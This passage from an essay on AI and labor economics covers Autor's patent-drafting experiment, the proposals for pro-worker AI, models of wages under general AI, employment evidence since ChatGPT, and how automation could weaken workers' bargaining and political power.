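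Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the experiment, paid the direct costs and supplied the tool. Autor's six co-authors were Google employees, Autor was a visiting fellow there, and the participating firms draft patents for the company. Google representatives described the paper as independent research by Autor. According to the registration, the AI group was twice as large partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users. These interests are a reason for caution about the improvement in drafts, but less of a concern for the finding about juniors, which does not make the product look good.

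Experience does not always protect people from losing skill. Scientific American describes a study of Polish endoscopists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After they began using AI to spot precancerous growths, they did significantly worse when it was unavailable. The study compared periods before and after the tool arrived rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed. The tasks also differ, since the tool flagged growths for the endoscopists, while the lawyers still had to judge and revise what theirs produced.

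The patent experiment also did not test AI working alone. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* quotes current and former lawyers for Google and Meta saying that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-written patents to human ones. If that is right, clients may soon not need lawyers for drafting, even lawyers who have become better at it with AI.

### Proposals for pro-worker AI

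Autor argues that the outcome depends on choices about how to develop and use AI. In a 2023 policy paper, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and their MIT colleague Simon Johnson made five proposals for the United States:

- Tax employers equally for hiring people and for buying equipment or software. The tax code now favors machines, so firms sometimes automate even when the machine is hardly better than the worker. Equal rates would remove that incentive.
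- Limit the surveillance of workers through workplace safety rules, and give workers more say in how employers use AI.
- Spend more public money on research into technology that complements people, which private companies do not prioritize.
- Create a center of AI expertise within the federal government, so that regulators can judge the technology without depending on the companies that sell it.
- Have that center advise public schools and health programs on whether products that supposedly help workers are suitable. These are large buyers, so their choices could influence what developers build.

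The three economists returned to the subject in a February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* reports that they distinguish five types of technology and consider only one, technology that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. By that standard, the 2024 essay's main proposal has an ambiguous effect on workers, because it gives more people access to existing tasks instead of creating new ones.

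The main objection to these proposals is that it is hard to know in advance which technology will help workers. Autor and Thompson point out that proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but an expert task for an editorial assistant, so the same software can help one and harm the other. In the study of new job titles, many patents counted as augmentation for one occupation and automation for another. An official deciding which research to fund or which product to buy would have to predict who will use the technology and for what. Equal taxation would not require anyone to classify the technology, but it would only remove a bias toward automation. Firms would still automate wherever machines were cheaper or better.

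## Whether the pattern holds when AI can do the new work too

Past machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. A loom wove cloth and a spreadsheet added up columns, but neither could do a job invented the following year, so new tasks went to people. General AI, which could do most or all economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, could take the new tasks too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three premises behind the more alarmed forecasts: AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks, employers will adopt it quickly, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. The history of new work is the usual answer to the third premise, but that answer holds only if people get the new jobs.

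In the earlier 100-task example, automation cut labor's share of income from 60 percent to 50, and the share stays there if machines also do the 10 new tasks. A second round of automation and new tasks lowers it to 40 percent. After six rounds people have no tasks left, even though 60 new tasks have appeared.

Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that new jobs mostly recombine basic mental operations that people have always performed, which is one reason to think AI could move into new tasks quickly. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all of these steps might need little extra development to do the job, though it could still do it badly if it is poor at combining them.

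### Comparative advantage and the $3 hour

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is a good argument that people could still find work, but a much weaker one about what they would earn.

Suppose AI can do an hour of someone's work for $3 of computing, and companies can buy as much computing as they like at that price. No employer will pay the person more than $3 for the same output. The person can still have a job at $2.90 an hour, because that is less than the AI costs. Comparative advantage only determines which job they should do. If it takes 50 cents of computing to match an hour of their filing and $3 to match an hour of their bookkeeping, they should do the bookkeeping, because it can pay up to $3 an hour instead of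 50 cents.

The ceiling is higher, or absent, in a few cases:

- **Scarce computing.** If data centers are busy with more valuable work, the price of computing rises. If the $3 becomes $30, so does the most an employer would pay a person.
- **Demand for a human as such.** Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for.
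- **Legal and moral limits.** Societies may insist that people remain judges, priests or lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

These exceptions may not cover many people. Displaced workers would compete for the protected jobs, pushing down pay wherever entry is easy. Demand for humans in these jobs may also weaken as AI improves. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never tired. Some surely would, but nobody knows how many or how much extra they would pay.

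### Two models of pay under general AI

Pascual Restrepo helped develop the theory in which new tasks restore demand for labor, and now sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. His 2025 model drops the assumption that people have an advantage in new tasks. It assumes instead that a finite amount of computing can eventually replicate any kind of work, including physical work done through machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It also assumes competitive markets in which labor and computing each earn what they add to output.

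Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so machines eventually do it all, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In the long run the highest wage a worker can get is

W = A × c,

where c is the computing needed to match an hour of the most computing-intensive work that person can do, and A is the value of what one unit of computing produces. Nothing in the formula depends on how rich the economy becomes. If all human work is equivalent to 10 units of computing and data centers supply another 10, workers get half of national income. If data centers supply 990, workers get 1 percent, for the same hourly pay. As computing grows, labor's share falls toward zero.

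Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so the market has to pay them at least that much in total. So the $3 example need not mean poverty, since AI would make many goods cheaper and $3 might buy a lot. But this minimum applies to workers as a group, and some could lose badly. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy, although he expects AI to expand the supply of both.

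In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over progressively harder ones. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about 3 years because displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks until labor is no longer scarce.

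The two results are more similar than they appear. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, full automation cuts the wage by nearly two-thirds, to what it would be in an economy with no machines. Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy without computing. Workers today earn more because they use machines that can't replace them, and Restrepo's guarantee would still hold if they lost that gain. Thompson and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

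Other assumptions give better outcomes. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks are always too hard for them, Korinek and Suh's model produces growth of about 2 percent a year and wages that keep rising. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they begin to recover around year 9 as investment catches up and the hardest tasks still need people. Wages could also rise if AI speeds up technological progress in general. Both models show that new work cannot guarantee high pay once machines can do it at a low and stable cost, but neither shows that general AI must make workers poorer.

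Thompson and colleagues think that point may be far off, partly because improvements in computer chips have slowed. They cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But that estimate concerns vision systems, and a general model could spread its development costs over far more tasks.

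### Autor's replies

Autor's main reply is that innovation opens new fields as well as automating old ones. He pointed out in a New York Times conversation, summarized by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), that cars, airplanes and telecommunications did not exist centuries ago and now employ many people. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is only so much new knowledge to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". They suggest that people may guide AI systems, interpret their output and decide which problems to give them.

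This argument is convincing that there will be new things to do, but it does not establish that people will do them. Autor and Thompson themselves give the counterexample of chess and Go, where teams of people and machines briefly beat machines alone, until the machines improved and the human partner no longer helped. Deciding what AI should be for is more likely to remain human work, since it depends on what people want. But it may not employ many people, and citizens already do some of it unpaid when they vote.

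Autor's second reply, made in the 2024 essay, is that rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs", barring a massive change in immigration policy. Everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 has already been born, so the supply of young workers is fairly certain, but the demand for them is uncertain. If a country goes from 100 workers to 80 while AI takes over half of a fixed amount of work, 80 people are available for what used to be 50 people's work. A shortage of workers also stops raising pay once employers can buy the same work from a data center. Aging does increase the need for care, and people may want some of that care from other people.

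Autor has also argued that robots capable of varied physical work remain far off. This could protect many jobs for a while, though driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Amazon also plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, according to Autor and Thompson. A delay in robotics would protect pay less than jobs, because office workers displaced by AI would compete for low-paid service work, as those displaced by computers did.

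Lichtenberg reports that Autor told Fortune in October 2026 that the danger is a mismatch, in which new specialties rarely go to the people who lose old ones, rather than a large net loss of jobs. Autor had described the same mismatch in the 2024 essay. The history of new work supports this view if AI automates only part of what people do. The view does not address the objection about general AI, because it rests on the assumption that people will fill the new roles.

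Autor does not claim that general AI is impossible. He and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. In June 2026, Autor debated the subject in the Wall Street Journal with Korinek and Martha Gimbel. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as doubting a world where "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value." Restrepo's model is compatible with that doubt, since human skills keep some value in it, but it is harder to say whether they keep enough to support a middle class.

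### What AI can do at work in late 2026

In his 2024 essay, Autor describes AI as a tool, like a calculator or a chainsaw, and expects its main role to be advising people as they make decisions. That was a fair description of the products in the experiments he cited, but it no longer covers everything AI does.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In those projects, AI replaces the freelancer's work instead of assisting with it.

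The research group Epoch AI reported weaker results the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task drawn from Epoch's work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. These weaknesses matter for new work, which offers fewer examples to copy. But they may not be permanent, given the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

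AI can also replace many people while remaining a tool for those who are left. Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did then. This is one person's judgment, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. If he is right, the remaining ten may become more valuable, but the other 25 would need new work.

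### Employment since ChatGPT

AI's effect on employment looks small so far. Esposito and Zhang, who both work for the company micro1, have made the most detailed attempt to explain why. They argue that job losses show up quickly in existing companies, while new jobs appear slowly, often in companies that don't exist yet.

They first looked at the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, companies in their first year added an average of 2.78 million US jobs annually, while older companies lost almost a million on net. The gap is partly arithmetic, because a company with no previous employees can only add jobs. A more informative figure is that companies founded since 1978 had 42 percent of all payroll jobs by 1998.

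They then compared industries by their exposure to automation patents. By 1982, industries with one standard deviation more exposure had lost an extra 5 percentage points of employment at established companies and gained less than one point at newer ones. By 1998, the estimated loss was 9.4 points and the estimated gain was 5.9, but each estimate was smaller than its margin of error. The evidence supports the early losses well but only suggests the later recovery.

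For the AI period, Esposito and Zhang used data on 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Industries with one standard deviation more exposure to language models lost an additional 1.1 percentage points of employment at existing workplaces, but the standard error was 1.9, so the true difference could easily be zero. New workplaces in exposed industries did not add more jobs than new workplaces in other industries.

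AI may still have had an effect. In one model's simulations, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by at most about 0.2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in payroll data. The model also predicts a recovery, but it assumes that people still do some tasks and check the AI's work, so it can't be used to predict the effects of general AI.

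Other studies that Esposito and Zhang review find more movement among particular groups:

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), Denmark | No effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption; rules out effects above 2% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), US | 16% relative fall in employment for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations |
| Revelio Labs (2026), US | The same gap at 20% by August 2026, and 7% for workers of all ages |
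| Marchesi and Tang (2026) | Over 10% more new firms in industries where AI helps most with starting one |
| Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) | About 20% more startups in more exposed industries, with smaller firms but net job growth |

SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, reports that unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In the New York Times conversation, Autor called the evidence on job losses inconclusive because tariffs and interest rates may also have affected hiring. That seems right for graduates as a whole. Tariffs and interest rates are a weaker explanation for the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI, though interest rates may have hurt software companies especially.

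The startup results are the best early sign that AI is creating work as well as removing it. But none of these studies can test the objection, because they cover a period when AI could not yet do most new tasks.

### From employment to leverage

People could keep their jobs and still lose much of their bargaining power. A strike works because the employer loses output that it can't get elsewhere. If a worker earns $25 an hour and AI can do the same work for $30, a strike costs the employer only $5 for each hour of that work, provided it can switch to AI quickly. The threat to strike would then put much less pressure on the employer. Employment figures would not show this loss of bargaining power, since the worker is still cheaper and might keep the job. The labor share might not show it either until pay started to fall.

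Restrepo makes the same point about whole economies, arguing that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but under general AI "we would not be missed." Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then receive less than the value of what they produce, contrary to an assumption behind Restrepo's wage results.

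Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy in which most citizens are seen as claimants rather than contributors "might not survive for long as a democracy." They think the crisis could come well before machines can do everything, if labor's share of income, now roughly 60 percent in industrialized economies, falls steeply within a decade or two.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to politics in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. A state that could run on AI and tax the AI's owners would have less reason to listen, even if nobody set out to take power away from the public.

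There is less evidence for this last step than for the economic argument. Autor and Thompson point to the long history of limiting the vote to landowners, and to the punitive way US lawmakers treat working-age adults without jobs. Retired people are a counterexample, since they often have considerable political influence without working. But they live in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work, and many own property or have pensions they earned while working. They show that people can keep political rights without a job, but not that a whole population could.

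Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital as a safeguard, which would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a universal basic income because income payments need continuing political support, whereas owners would have property and, if the shares carry votes, some control. This capital would replace part of the leverage people now get from their labor. But ownership would take decades to spread if governments gave shares only to recent and future generations, and people would still depend on the state to protect their property.
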